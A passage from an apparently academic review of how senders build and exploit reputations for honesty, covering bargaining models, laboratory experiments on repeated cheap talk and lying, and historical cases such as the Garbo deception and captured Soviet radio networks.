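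An opportunist who knows that the company is counting her claims will limit her bluffs. If she claims to be bound in only 30 percent of disputes, choosing those with the largest prizes, she makes the claim as often as an honest leader would, and the company's suspicion stays at 50 percent. Each claim then has an even chance of being true, above the 23 percent at which the company should yield. The company could catch her only by noticing that she claims to be bound whenever it is most profitable, but honest leaders may also have the most reason to bind themselves then.

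### Losing the use of diplomacy

The closest models come from the study of disputes between states. A government tells a rival, perhaps in private, that it will fight over some issue, and the rival has to decide whether to believe the threat. The government is announcing what it will do and need not claim that it has no choice, but if the rival gives way, the announcement is just as hard to check as such a claim.

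In Anne Sartori's 2002 theory, a state caught bluffing can't use diplomacy in later disputes because other states stop believing it. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes the mechanism as states hesitating to send misleading signals because they want to keep a bargaining reputation. In Sartori's theory, a state's stakes vary from one dispute to the next. Being believed is therefore valuable because it lets a state concede the issues it cares little about and still deter rivals over those it would fight for.

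Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, likewise trace credibility to the future gains from an honest record. In one version of their model the record belongs to the country, and in the other it belongs to the individual leader. When it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove a leader whom a rival has caught bluffing, since rivals will listen to a successor with a clean record. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home.

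In both theories, the penalty follows only if the bluff fails. A successful bluff leaves the state's credibility intact and gives citizens no evidence against their leader, and they may well thank the leader for the result. So the penalty deters bluffing only to the extent that receivers resist. Let B be what the sender gains if the receiver yields, L the value to the sender of being believed in all later disputes, and r the share of claims that receivers resist. A bluff gains B with probability 1 − r and loses L with probability r, so the sender has no expected gain from bluffing if r is at least B/(B + L).

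Suppose being believed is worth 1 in each later dispute and the discount factor is 0.9, so L is 9. In an ordinary dispute, where B is 1, receivers need to resist one claim in ten to make bluffing unprofitable. In a dispute worth ten times as much, they need to resist 53 percent of claims. The theories of Sartori and of Guisinger and Smith therefore give good reason to believe a state most of the time in a long series of similar disputes, but much less reason to believe it in a single dispute that outweighs the others.

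Domestic punishment can make up some of the difference. If a leader caught bluffing also lost an office worth 81 to her, the total penalty would be 90, and resisting one claim in ten would again be enough in the dispute worth 10. But the punishment deters her only if she expects it. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, questions why citizens would punish a leader for being caught in a bluff that may have been the best policy. If the citizens want the same things as the leader and she bluffed because the odds favored it, they would have bluffed too. They then have no reason to remove her, and a foreign government that understands this won't find her claims more credible because she could lose office.

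Guisinger and Smith's citizens replace the leader because rivals no longer believe her, and they need not disapprove of the bluff itself. Replacing her helps only if the bad record leaves with her. But if a country can erase a bad reputation by changing its leader, it has less reason to protect its reputation in the first place, as Renshon, Dafoe and Huth point out in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. (The same would be true of a sender that could change its name.) In their two survey experiments, which concerned reputations for standing firm rather than for honesty, the leader's part of the reputation was about half as large as the country's, so about two thirds of the effect of past conduct would survive a change of leader.

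### Smaller stakes and slower growth

A receiver that controls the agenda can keep each stake small compared with what the sender would gain from being believed later. If a company replaced one ten-year contract with ten yearly ones, it would reduce the gain from any single bluff to about a tenth, and a union leader caught bluffing in the second year would have less credibility in the eight negotiations that remained. But the company would have to negotiate ten times instead of once and would be less certain of its future wages. There would also be no later contract to deter bluffing over the last one. And many decisive moments can't be divided, or come at a time that the other side has chosen.

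When suspicion is high, the parties can start with small stakes and raise them gradually. In the model by Atakan and colleagues, the receiver has the hidden bias, so the party that acts on the advice builds the reputation. Like the union leader, that party restrains itself because the future matters more than the present. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the first stakes have to be and the faster they have to grow. When the biased party wants a decision 0.75 higher than the other side does, the model's formula implies that the first of ten decisions carries about 0.04 percent of the total stake and the last carries 56 percent. When the difference is 1, the first carries about 0.0003 percent.

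The parties therefore decide almost nothing important for most of the relationship, and the delay is longest where the conflict is greatest. Atakan and colleagues find that both sides would like to spread the total stake over as many periods as possible. Neither wants an arrangement in which a biased party reveals itself at the start, because communication would then end. Spreading the stake suits two parties who gain from talking to each other, but is less suitable for a company that mainly needs to know, before the one dispute that could ruin it, whether it is dealing with an opportunist.

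Starting with small disputes does not by itself test commitment claims. If the company yields to such claims in a small dispute, then a medium one, then a large one, it learns no more than if it had started with the large one. To learn more, it would have to resist some of the claims made in small disputes, where a mistake does little harm. An opportunist can prepare for that by really binding herself in small disputes, or by striking at a loss in them, as Kreps and Wilson's ordinary shop does with its early price wars. The company would learn most from resisting a claim in a dispute large enough that an unbound leader would rather back down than strike, but a mistake there does serious harm.

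### Resisting some claims

The company could also resist a fixed share of all claims, whatever it believes about the leader making them. In the example with 100 leaders, suppose again that the value of being believed later is 9 and that a leader who backs down loses it. If the company resists just often enough to make bluffing unprofitable, no opportunist bluffs, and only the six honest leaders who are bound make the claim. The company then pays the following price:

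| Sender's gain if the company yields | Share of claims the company must resist | Strikes per 1,000 leaders | Company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 53% | 32 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 92% | 55 | 2.27 |

All of these payoffs are better than the 2.22 the company would get by resisting everybody, though the difference is small by the last row. Every strike in the table is a dispute with a leader who had told the truth. The policy makes false claims unprofitable by occasionally punishing both sides for a true one.

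The policy of resisting is also hard to keep to. If no opportunist bluffs, every claim is true, and a company that hears one would rather yield and get 0 than resist and get −10. Leaders who foresee this will start bluffing again. To prevent that, the company would need to bind itself to resist or build a reputation for resisting, and its announcement of the policy would itself be a commitment claim that leaders have to evaluate. If it can do neither, enough opportunists will bluff to bring the probability that a claim is true back down to 23 percent. At that probability, the company is willing to resist some claims, and its average payoff falls back to 2.22.

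### Evidence from elsewhere and time to prepare

A receiver can learn whether a claim was true without resisting it if the truth sometimes comes out later. Minutes of a union meeting may leak, or a former official may publish her memoirs. If every successful bluff were later discovered and the sender lost its credibility, the company in the second row of the table would need to resist only 10 percent of claims instead of 53. Later discovery alone wouldn't deter bluffing there, because the sender would gain 10 from a successful bluff and lose only 9 when it was discovered.

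Dilmé and Kolb study the effect of such news on the chain store. In their model, a public signal about whether the shop is tough arrives in every period, even if nobody enters. The signals tend to lower an ordinary shop's reputation, so it gains less from fighting. If the signals are informative enough and fighting costs more than a certain amount, a small chance that the shop is tough no longer deters nearly all competitors in a long game, however patient the shop is. If the signals are weak enough, full deterrence survives. But a source that is more informative by the usual statistical standards doesn't always weaken deterrence more. For a receiver, this means that steady independent evidence can undermine a bluffer's reputation without anyone having to risk a fight, but somewhat better evidence may not help.

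In Trager's model, a threatened state can also arm, look for allies or strike first, instead of choosing at once between yielding and resisting. These possible reactions make bluffing risky, even if no one keeps a record of a state's past statements. In 1876, Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Trager argues that such a noncommittal answer put hardly any of Germany's reputation at risk, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. The answer was credible because Germany could expect Russia to treat it as less of a friend afterwards.

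If a company built up stocks whenever a union leader claimed to be bound, bluffing would become less attractive in the same way, since a bluff would make the leader's next real strike less effective. The company would have to pay for the stocks even when the claim was false. Trager also finds that a receiver's reputation for preparing can keep sincere senders from speaking. A state that is resolved to fight, and thinks its rival doesn't know it, may say nothing so that it can catch the rival unprepared. Some wars in the model begin this way, even though the rival would have given in to a threat.

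## Laboratory experiments with repeated senders and receivers

Ettinger and Jehiel solved a twenty-period game in which a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's can build a record of truthful announcements and then lie in period 5. In theory, building that record raises the sender's earnings by only about 6 percent, because a rational receiver expects the lie. Between 2007 and 2019, they also ran the game in a Paris laboratory with 417 people, mostly undergraduates. Senders used this strategy more often than in the theoretical solution and earned more by doing so, because most receivers didn't expect the lie.

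### Four truths and a lie

In a standard session, eight people played opposed senders, two computer programs played honest senders, and ten people played receivers. As in the theory, period 5 counted five times as much as any other. Everyone played five rounds of twenty periods, and the computer formed new pairs between rounds. Participants earned €15.45 on average.

Human senders could choose when to lie but not how often, because the computer assigned each of them 9, 10 or 11 lies per round. Ettinger and Jehiel fixed the number because they wanted to study the timing of lies, not students' reluctance to lie. Receivers didn't know how senders earned their money. They knew only that four in five senders were human and that human senders lied, on average, in half of the periods.

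Over ten standard sessions, 28 percent of human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the key period. That is twice the 14 percent expected of rational players and above the theory's maximum of 25 percent. Of every 100 senders, about 22 were people who did this and 20 were honest programs. A receiver who had heard four true announcements should therefore have considered the fifth about equally likely to be true or false.

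Receivers doubted the key period's announcement much less than that. They were not doubtful enough about it, and they were too doubtful about ordinary announcements. Their average doubt, measured by how far they moved from the announcement, fell from 33 percent in period 1 to about 29 percent in period 5, with no rise at the key period. If the sender told the truth in the key period too, doubt fell to 11 percent by period 9, but it stayed above 6 percent even after 18 true announcements, when the sender was almost certainly a program.

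Senders who built trust before lying earned 3.61 over the first five periods, while those who lied earlier earned 2.92. Both would earn about 2.38 in equilibrium. Even the early liars earned more than that because receivers who had caught a liar often guessed too boldly. A receiver who names 0 or 1 at random gives the sender an average of 1/2 per period, twice as much as one who always names 1/2. In their 2016 manuscript, Ettinger and Jehiel compare these receivers to children trying to outguess each other at rock-paper-scissors.

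Some receivers were more cautious. Ettinger and Jehiel looked at the 212 cases in which a receiver had heard four true announcements in a row. In 57 percent of them, the receiver was incautious, and their doubt never rose, even in period 5. In 24 percent, the receiver was cautious, and their doubt fell until period 4 and then rose in period 5. The cautious receivers could expect to earn 6.95 over the five periods and the incautious ones 6.15. A receiver who ignored every announcement and always named 1/2 would have earned 6.75, more than the incautious receivers could expect.

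### Reasoning from an average

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that most receivers are "coarse". These receivers know that human senders lie half the time, but wrongly assume that a human sender is equally likely to lie in every period. Apart from this mistake, they apply Bayes' rule correctly.

Of every 100 senders, 80 are human and 20 are programs. Coarse receivers expect half of the human senders to lie in period 1, half of the remaining 40 to lie in period 2, and so on. After four true announcements, they expect only 5 human senders to have a clean record, along with all 20 programs. They then put the chance of facing a human at 5/25, or 20 percent, and since they expect a human to lie half the time, they put the chance that the next announcement is a lie at 10 percent.

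| Period | Human senders expected to have a clean record | Coarse receiver's suspicion | Coarse receiver's doubt | Doubt in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80% | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 40 | 67% | 33% | 31% |
| 3 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 5 (key) | 5 | 20% | 10% | 35% |

In the first three periods, coarse receivers doubt announcements about as much as rational receivers do, and in the fourth they are more cautious than necessary. Their mistake hurts them only in the key period.

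A sender who understands this will wait until period 5 to lie. The four true announcements earn only 0.36 in total, but the lie earns 5 × 0.9² = 4.05, which brings the total to 4.41. A sender who lies at once earns 2.36 over the five periods.

In the full account, a quarter of the people in each role are rational and the rest are coarse. The rational senders all tell four truths and then lie in the key period. Coarse senders don't notice that telling the truth now makes a later lie more profitable, so they lie at random, and one in 32 of them follows the same pattern by chance. In total, 27 percent of senders follow it. Rational receivers behave like coarse ones for four periods, to avoid alerting the sender, and then name 1/2 in the key period. According to the manuscript's calculations, waiting to lie remains worthwhile for rational senders if up to 57 percent of people are rational.

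Ettinger and Jehiel chose one quarter to fit the 28 percent of senders who cashed in, so that match isn't evidence for their theory. But with the same figure, the theory's predictions come close to two other results. It predicts that 25 percent of receivers would be cautious, and 24 percent were. It predicts that cashing in would earn 3.71, and it earned 3.61.

Receivers' stated beliefs also support the theory. In four extra sessions reported in the manuscript, Ettinger and Jehiel asked receivers in each period how likely the sender was to be a program. Incautious receivers' estimates rose steadily, as if a true announcement in period 5 were no more informative than one in period 4. Cautious receivers' estimates dipped slightly in period 5 and jumped after a true announcement in that period. These receivers had apparently realised that a human sender with a clean record would probably lie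 in period 5, and were not simply nervous about the higher stakes.

The theory fits the average doubt in period 5 less well. If three quarters of receivers had a doubt of 10 percent and the rest had 50 percent, the average would be 20 percent, not 29. Receivers may also have reasoned from an average because the instructions gave them one, and the manuscript suggests that coarse reasoning is more common where such averages are prominent. But a mistaken belief about how many senders are programs would not explain the results, since receivers who held it would still become more doubtful in period 5.

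### Changing the stake, the information and the ending

Thirteen more sessions tested variations of the game:

| Version | Human senders that cashed in | Equilibrium share | Cautious receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% | 24% |
| One program in ten senders | 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Key period has a weight of 10 | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| Receivers know senders' payoffs | 19% | 14% | 25% |
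| Game ends after period 5 | 5% | 14% | 18% |

Halving the share of programs should have almost halved the share of senders who told the truth until the key period and then lied, but it had little effect. Doubling the weight of the key period should have led more senders to wait until then to lie, but fewer did. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a key period with more weight attracts more attention from receivers, and that senders expected this. The resulting share of 19 percent is close to the equilibrium share, but waiting to lie was still far too profitable for an equilibrium. According to the manuscript, it earned 6.75 over five periods, while lying earlier earned 4.03.

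The fixed number of lies doesn't seem to have produced the main result. The manuscript reports four sessions in which senders could lie as often as they liked. They lied 46 percent of the time, and 28 percent of them cashed in, the same share as in the standard sessions. However, receivers in these sessions still learned how often human senders had lied in earlier rounds, so they could reason from an average.

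Being told how senders earned their money didn't protect receivers at first. Senders who cashed in earned 3.75 in the first round and 3.86 in the second, while those using other strategies earned 2.98 and 2.57. From the third round on, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Receivers learned mainly from their own losses. In the last two rounds of the standard sessions, 30 percent of receivers who had already met a sender that exploited its reputation were cautious, compared with 3 percent of those who hadn't. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, the figures were 60 and 17 percent. These differences are large, although the groups are small. A receiver who faces only one decisive moment in a lifetime can't learn this way. Ettinger and Jehiel add that new people keep replacing experienced ones, so there will always be someone to deceive.

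The result for the shortest game remains unexplained. When the game ended after period 5, only 5 percent of senders (about 12 out of 240) cashed in by telling the truth four times and then lying. Rational players would have behaved as in the longer game. These senders seem to have lied more or less at random, which would produce that sequence about 3 percent of the time. Cashing in was not obviously a bad strategy. In the manuscript's figures, it earned 3.53 and the others earned 3.16, a difference that was not statistically significant.

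Senders could choose how many lies to tell in both the short game and the four free sessions, where 28 percent cashed in, so the difference seems to come from the length of the game. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the key period may stand out more when it is also the last, or that people may reason differently in a simpler game, but they admit that they have no good explanation. It would be risky to conclude from three sessions that people rarely cash in when the decisive moment comes at the end of the relationship.

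In some ways these receivers had an easier task than most people who have to judge a record. They knew which period was the key one and how common honest senders were, and they learned the truth after every announcement. Most of them still trusted a clean record too much. But a key period was probably worth only about a euro to them, and people with more to lose might think harder. The largest stake was only ten times the ordinary one. The honest senders were all programs, so the experiment can't show how many people would stay honest when they could earn more by lying.

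### Honesty that receivers did not pay for

In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a receiver can use the record to estimate whether it faces a program or a person. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, removed that uncertainty, so that only the prospect of future dealings could keep a sender honest. In each period a computer picked left or right, and the sender saw the result and recommended a direction. The receiver then chose left, middle or right. The payoffs in dollars (sender's first), which Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, give along with the instructions, were:

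| | Receiver chooses left | Receiver chooses middle | Receiver chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer picked left | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Computer picked right | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |

The sender always wants the receiver to choose left. A receiver who learns nothing from the sender does best to choose middle, which gives the sender $1 and the receiver $2. After each period, there was a 75 percent chance that the same two people would play again, so they could always expect three more periods on average.

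Honesty would benefit both players. If the sender always told the truth and the receiver always followed the advice, the sender would average $1.50 and the receiver would get $3. But when the computer picks right, the sender can gain $3 by lying. If the receiver then ignored the sender for good, the sender would lose 50 cents in each of about three later periods, or $1.50 in total, which isn't enough to prevent the lie.

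The receiver can solve this by choosing middle whenever the sender says "right". The sender then gets $1 for reporting what it would rather hide. On average, the sender earns $2 and the receiver earns $2.50. A lie gains the sender $2 immediately but loses it about $3 later. The receiver could gain $1 by choosing right once, but would lose about $1.50 later if the sender then stopped telling the truth. Both therefore have a reason to keep to the arrangement. Wilson and Vespa call the sender's share an "information rent".

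Most pairs didn't find this solution. Each participant played with 20 partners in turn. With the last eight of them, senders told the truth only 26 percent of the time when the computer had picked "right", which was not significantly more often than when partners changed every period. When senders said "left", receivers chose middle 69 percent of the time. The pairs were close to babbling, even though both sides could have earned more.

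One possible reason is that a truthful "left" is weak evidence that a sender is honest, since a liar would say the same. Wilson and Vespa tested this by having senders decide in advance what they would say if the computer picked left and if it picked right, and showing receivers the whole plan after each period. Honest senders could then prove their honesty from the start. Senders' rate of truth-telling when the computer picked right rose to only 32 percent.

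Allowing the pair to chat before they started helped much more. Truth-telling rose to 80 percent, and receivers followed a recommendation to go left 83 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent before. In about three quarters of the chats, someone proposed exchanging the truth for a choice of middle. Senders typically promised to be honest and asked receivers to choose middle so that the senders still made a dollar. Hardly anyone mentioned punishment. In another version, receivers could pay the sender directly, and truth-telling rose to 57 percent.

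Wilson and Vespa conclude that the pairs had failed to agree on how to divide the gains from honesty. Their estimates of individual strategies support this. Without chat, about 24 percent of senders seem to have been willing to tell the truth as long as the receiver paid them for it, but only about 8 percent of receivers followed the matching strategy. However, about four in ten chats also mentioned honesty. Some senders may have told the truth because they had promised to or because they liked their partner.

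A receiver who wants honest reports may therefore have to give up some of the benefit. The mayor in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* does something similar when she approves some of the firm's bad projects. But this arrangement would fail if one period mattered much more than the others. If it counted ten times as much, a lie in that period would gain the sender $20 and still cost it only about $3 later. Every period in this experiment had the same stake, so the experiment can't show whether people used to honest dealing would resist such a temptation.

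### Lies that nobody can expose

In both experiments described above, the receiver always learned whether an announcement was true. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Chloe Tergiman and Marie Claire Villeval let senders choose how likely their lies were to be discovered.

The sender plays a project manager who sees three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. The manager announces the number of stars to an investor, who decides whether to invest. The computer then turns over one of the cards, and an investment succeeds if that card has a star. The investor never sees the other two.

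The computer turns over one of the three cards at random, which makes some lies much safer than others. If a manager announces three stars, the lie is certain to be exposed if she has none, and has a two in three chance of exposure if she has one and a one in three chance if she has two. Announcing two stars is always safe, because both a star and a blank are consistent with it.

The participants, mostly students in Lyon, played 27 periods. They knew only that there would be between 20 and 40, so they couldn't plan around the last one. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise. The investor kept 100 tokens by not investing, and got 300 if an investment succeeded and 30 if it failed. In one version, each manager met a randomly chosen investor in each period. In the other, the same two people stayed together, so the investor could remember how the manager had behaved.

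Fixed pairs reduced the share of false announcements from 50 to 31 percent. They also changed which lies people told. Among managers who lied at least once, the shares that ever told each kind of lie were:

| Kind of lie | New investor in each period | Same investor throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be exposed | 44% | 3% |
| Two in three chance of exposure | 63% | 13% |
| One in three chance of exposure | 77% | 50% |
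| Impossible to expose | 86% | 97% |

Tergiman and Villeval describe this as managers replacing detectable lies with deniable ones. But their figures for managers with exactly one star suggest that, in fixed pairs, these managers mostly replaced detectable lies with the truth and told deniable lies about as often as before. The share that announced three stars fell from 26 to 3 percent, the share that announced two stars went from 44 to 46 percent, and the share that told the truth rose from 28 to 50 percent.

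Investors in fixed pairs often stopped investing with a manager they had caught lying. They did not respond this way to deniable lies, and managers who told only those earned more. A manager with no detected lies was therefore not necessarily honest. Only 3 percent of managers in fixed pairs never lied, compared with 17 percent of those who kept meeting new investors.

An investor who counted announcements could still have found evidence that a manager was lying. An honest manager would announce two or three stars half the time. Managers in fixed pairs did so 72 percent of the time, or in about 19 of 27 periods. An honest manager would have less than a 3 percent chance of reaching 19 or more. A union leader's repeated claims to be bound provide the same kind of evidence. In the experiment, though, the evidence would have become strong only after most of the 27 periods had passed.

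A commitment claim that the receiver accepts also cannot be exposed as a lie, so this experiment is the closest of the four to that problem. It suggests that concern for their record mainly stops people from telling lies that might be discovered. But Tergiman and Villeval deliberately made lying attractive to managers and not very harmful to investors. An investor who knew nothing would expect to earn 165 tokens by investing and 100 by not investing. Even with one star, investing paid 120 on average, so an investor lost by believing a lie only when the manager had no stars. People might tell fewer deniable lies if the victim stood to lose everything.

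### Advisers who hold back

An adviser who tells the truth may still get a bad record, because advice can also fail when other people don't follow it. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied this with groups of one adviser and five investors who stayed together for 20 rounds. Each investor could keep 7 tokens or invest them. Those who invested got one token for every person who invested, plus the project's quality, a whole number from 0 to 5.

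Investors could therefore profit only if the quality was at least 3 and enough of them invested. All five had to invest at a quality of 3, but three were enough at a quality of 5. The adviser received a sometimes incorrect estimate of the quality and recommended investing or not. Unless the quality was 0, the adviser earned 10 if everyone invested and 2 otherwise. So at a quality of 1 or 2, the adviser wanted everyone to invest even though no investor could profit. Afterwards the investors saw the true quality, the recommendation and how many people had invested.

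Suppose for simplicity that the adviser's estimates are always right. At a quality of 1 or 2, a misleading recommendation that everyone follows gains the adviser 8. If investors responded by never investing again, the adviser would average only 3.33 per round afterwards. An adviser who recommends only projects that help investors averages 7.33, so the punishment would lose the adviser 4 per round. Restraint is therefore more profitable for most of the game, but not at the end, when too few rounds remain for these losses to exceed the gain of 8.

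Cooper and colleagues found that real advisers frequently recommended investing when investors were certain to lose, but more often held back. Many also held back when a successful project would have benefited everyone but needed nearly everyone to invest. The less often advisers recommended investing, the more investors followed them when they did. An unprofitable recommendation made investors less willing to follow the next one, even if it had failed only because too few people had followed it.

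In a comparison treatment, a computer recommended every project with an estimated quality above 0, which would be best for the adviser if there were only one round. Investors earned significantly less with these automated advisers than with human ones. The advisers earned no more, because bad advice led investors to stop listening. In 41 percent of cases, some investors invested and others didn't, compared with 22 to 34 percent in the other treatments.

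Of the changes Cooper and colleagues tried, giving human advisers more accurate estimates helped the advisers most. It helped them more than letting investors check afterwards what the adviser had known. Advisers with more accurate estimates made fewer honest mistakes, and investors were more willing to follow them. In another treatment, investors received the same information as the adviser, so the adviser could tell them nothing new about the project. They still responded strongly to the recommendation because it helped them predict what the other investors would do.

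At the end of the experiment, each adviser moved to a new group that could see how the adviser had behaved in the old one. Investors were less likely to follow advisers who had given more bad advice before, even after Cooper and colleagues controlled for what had happened in the new group. The receivers in Paris also reacted sensibly to a bad record. After they caught a lie, their average doubt rose to 47.5 percent, close to the ideal of 50. They made mistakes mainly when a sender's record was clean and the stake suddenly rose. Every round in the adviser experiment counted equally, so it can't show whether investors would have made the same mistake with an adviser who had always been right.

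## Evidence from double agents, threats between states and online sellers

The student receivers in Paris had little to lose by trusting a clean record, but armies, governments and online traders can lose far more. Researchers have used their archives, records of disputes and customer ratings to study whether people build a reputation for honesty and then exploit it by lying.

### Moscow and the captured transmitters

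A counterintelligence service that captures an enemy spy can keep his radio running and write his reports for him. Ettinger and Jehiel introduce their experiment by describing a German operation of this kind, called a *Funkspiel*, or radio game. It used transmitters of the Red Orchestra, the Soviet Union's most important spy network in the Second World War. The Germans persuaded some captured spies to cooperate and kept sending Moscow reports, some of which were accurate and important, at least at first. Ettinger and Jehiel guess that the Germans wanted to keep Moscow's trust high so they could deceive it at a key moment.

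The game with Leopold Trepper, who ran the network in France, only partly matches that guess. The Germans arrested him at his dentist's on 5 December 1942 and began transmitting in his name on Christmas Day. They hoped to mislead Moscow about their military plans, but also to catch other Soviet agents, find the French Communist Party's secret transmitter and penetrate Soviet intelligence in Switzerland. For the last three aims, they only needed Moscow to keep replying. A statement in the CIA's file on Horst Kopkow, a Gestapo officer, describes three such games as disappointing because they didn't lead the Germans to more of the Soviet organisation in the West.

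Useful truths also helped the enemy. In 1943, to strengthen Moscow's confidence in Trepper, the Germans sent an up-to-date report on what they knew about British forces in the Mediterranean, which Moscow urgently needed to judge the chances of a second front. Most of the military reports were much vaguer, because the German commander in the west had to approve the release of any real information and was reluctant to do so.

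Moscow kept asking for exact details. On 5 June 1943 the commander objected that the game could continue only if the answers were as exact as the questions, and that he could no longer take responsibility for supplying them. He released some more material twelve days later. In Sobel's model, a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's must give up chances to lie in order to keep a clean record. Moscow's questions made that sacrifice larger, because they concerned things that a real spy would gladly have reported but that the German army wanted to keep secret.

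Moscow could also check the answers. Its network in Switzerland was receiving information from the German high command almost as soon as German officers did. The Germans were also careless, and on 30 July 1943 they sent the same message, word for word, from Trepper and from Victor Sukolov, another captured agent, who was supposed to be in Marseille.

It is uncertain whether Moscow was fooled even for a time. Trepper escaped in September 1943 and told the friend who hid him that he had smuggled out a report of his arrest within two or three weeks. If so, Moscow was deceiving the Germans for most of the game. Heinz Pannwitz, who took charge of the German operation after the arrest, rejected this theory and pointed out that Trepper had betrayed far more people than he needed to. A source the CIA called CARETINA believed that after the escape the Germans even made Moscow suspect Trepper of working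 for them.

Sukolov's transmitter stayed on the air until the end of the war, and its purpose is also unclear. According to a CIA analysis, one set of instructions to a network connected with it could have served to gather material for deceiving Moscow, intelligence for the Germans, or intelligence for the Russians without the Germans' knowledge.

The radio game is therefore good evidence that a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's will give up true information to gain trust. It provides little evidence that the sender can then exploit that trust, since the accounts of Trepper's game describe no decisive lie that Moscow believed because of the true reports.

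### Garbo's late truths and his lie of 9 June

The British did get the Germans to believe such a lie. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism, persuaded German intelligence to hire him as a spy in England, and from 1942 he worked for MI5, the British Security Service, under the code name Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each. From the beginning, MI5's priority was to make the Germans trust its agents enough for the Allies to use them in a military deception.

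Much of what Garbo reported was true, but the British timed the most important truths so that they would do little harm. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo reported that one of his imaginary agents had seen a convoy leave the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 sent the report by airmail, postmarked well before the landings, and made sure it arrived too late. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but his latest reports had been "magnificent".

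MI5 tried the same thing with the Normandy landings. Garbo told the Germans to listen for an urgent message at three in the morning on 6 June 1944, when he would report that troops in Southampton were about to leave for France. The German operator missed the appointment. Garbo complained bitterly, and the Germans trusted him more than before.

Garbo told the lie three days later, in the early hours of 9 June, when the Allies were still vulnerable in Normandy. He reported that the landings there were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The day before, according to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO*, the German high command had authorised an armoured division of the SS and the Fifteenth Army to move to Normandy. Garbo had also claimed that 75 divisions had assembled in England before the landings, according to the BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*.

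The Germans accepted the warning. MI5 writes that they kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions near Calais throughout July and August, and that the German commander-in-chief, von Rundstedt, overruled Rommel's proposal to send them to Normandy.

These events closely follow the pattern in Ettinger and Jehiel's game, but Garbo gave up much less to build his record than the theory requires. In their game, the receiver acts on each announcement, so every true announcement lowers the payoff of a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's. The Germans could not act on a report of a convoy that had already landed its troops. Garbo's accurate reports did suggest that he had good sources, but a British-controlled agent would have been just as willing as an honest one to send them late.

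The lateness of Garbo's reports was a reason for suspicion. Suppose the Germans had put the chance that he was under British control at 20 percent, and expected a real spy to deliver half of his most important reports in time and a controlled one none. After two accurate but late reports, they should have raised that chance to 50 percent. Instead, they seem to have counted the reports as successes. They could also blame the second report's lateness on their own radio operator.

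The Germans misread another clue on 9 June, when Garbo's message kept him on the air for two hours. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes David Kahn, who writes that such a long transmission gave British direction-finding vans plenty of time to locate a spy, and that the risk impressed on the Germans how important the message was. It also quotes Ben Macintyre, who thinks they should have noticed how unlikely it was that Garbo could transmit for so long without being detected. A message that appears very risky to send can come from a sincere sender or from one who knows there is no risk.

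Moscow could check Trepper's reports against a source that the Germans didn't control. The Germans who received Garbo's reports had other agents in Britain, but some of these also worked for MI5 and supported the same story. Agreement among several agents with clean records is weak evidence if one opponent may be writing all their reports.

The lie's contribution is harder to establish. Hitler already thought Calais was the most likely landing place, and the Allies had invented an army group in south-east England to encourage that belief. The German high command might have kept many of the divisions there even without Garbo. This account also comes from MI5, which may overstate one of its own greatest successes. Still, the message arrived just after an order to send reinforcements, and the divisions stayed near Calais, as Garbo wanted.

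The lie didn't end Garbo's reputation either. No second landing had come by late July, yet on the 29th the Germans told him he had been awarded the Iron Cross. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a lie exposes the sender at once. A false report about an enemy's intentions is easier to excuse, since the enemy may have changed its plans. Garbo's lie could therefore pass for an honest mistake, like those of the market guru in Benabou and Laroque's model.

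### States that threaten and states that yield

Governments deal with one another for much longer than spies and their handlers do. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, Sartori (2005) looks for evidence that a state caught bluffing is believed less in later disputes, as her theory predicts.

Sartori's main historical case is Chinese diplomacy in 1950, when the United States dismissed China's threats as bluffs before Chinese troops entered the Korean War. She also tests statistically whether reputations for honesty make diplomacy more successful in later disputes. Later researchers count her book among the evidence that such reputations exist.

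To test statistically whether a government was honest, researchers have to infer what it meant. If a state threatens war, its rival resists and no war follows, the state may have been bluffing, or it may have intended to fight until it learned something new. Researchers can code the retreat from the historical record, but they can rarely observe what the state intended.

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) avoided this difficulty by studying a different reputation, that for resolve, or willingness to risk war. They used data on 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they examined whether one started a dispute with the other.

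They counted a country as having damaged its reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and as having improved it if it used force and won. Each event had its full weight in the following year and lost a tenth of that weight every year until it disappeared after a decade. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also allowed for military capabilities, distance, alliances and democracy, among other things. Their main results were:

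| What the country did | Its chance of facing a new challenge the next year |
|---|---|
| Yielded, compared with no yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes it had recently been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the rival it had yielded to | About 1.6 times as high |
| Yielded over territory (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
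| Fought and won, compared with no such victory in ten years | About a third lower |

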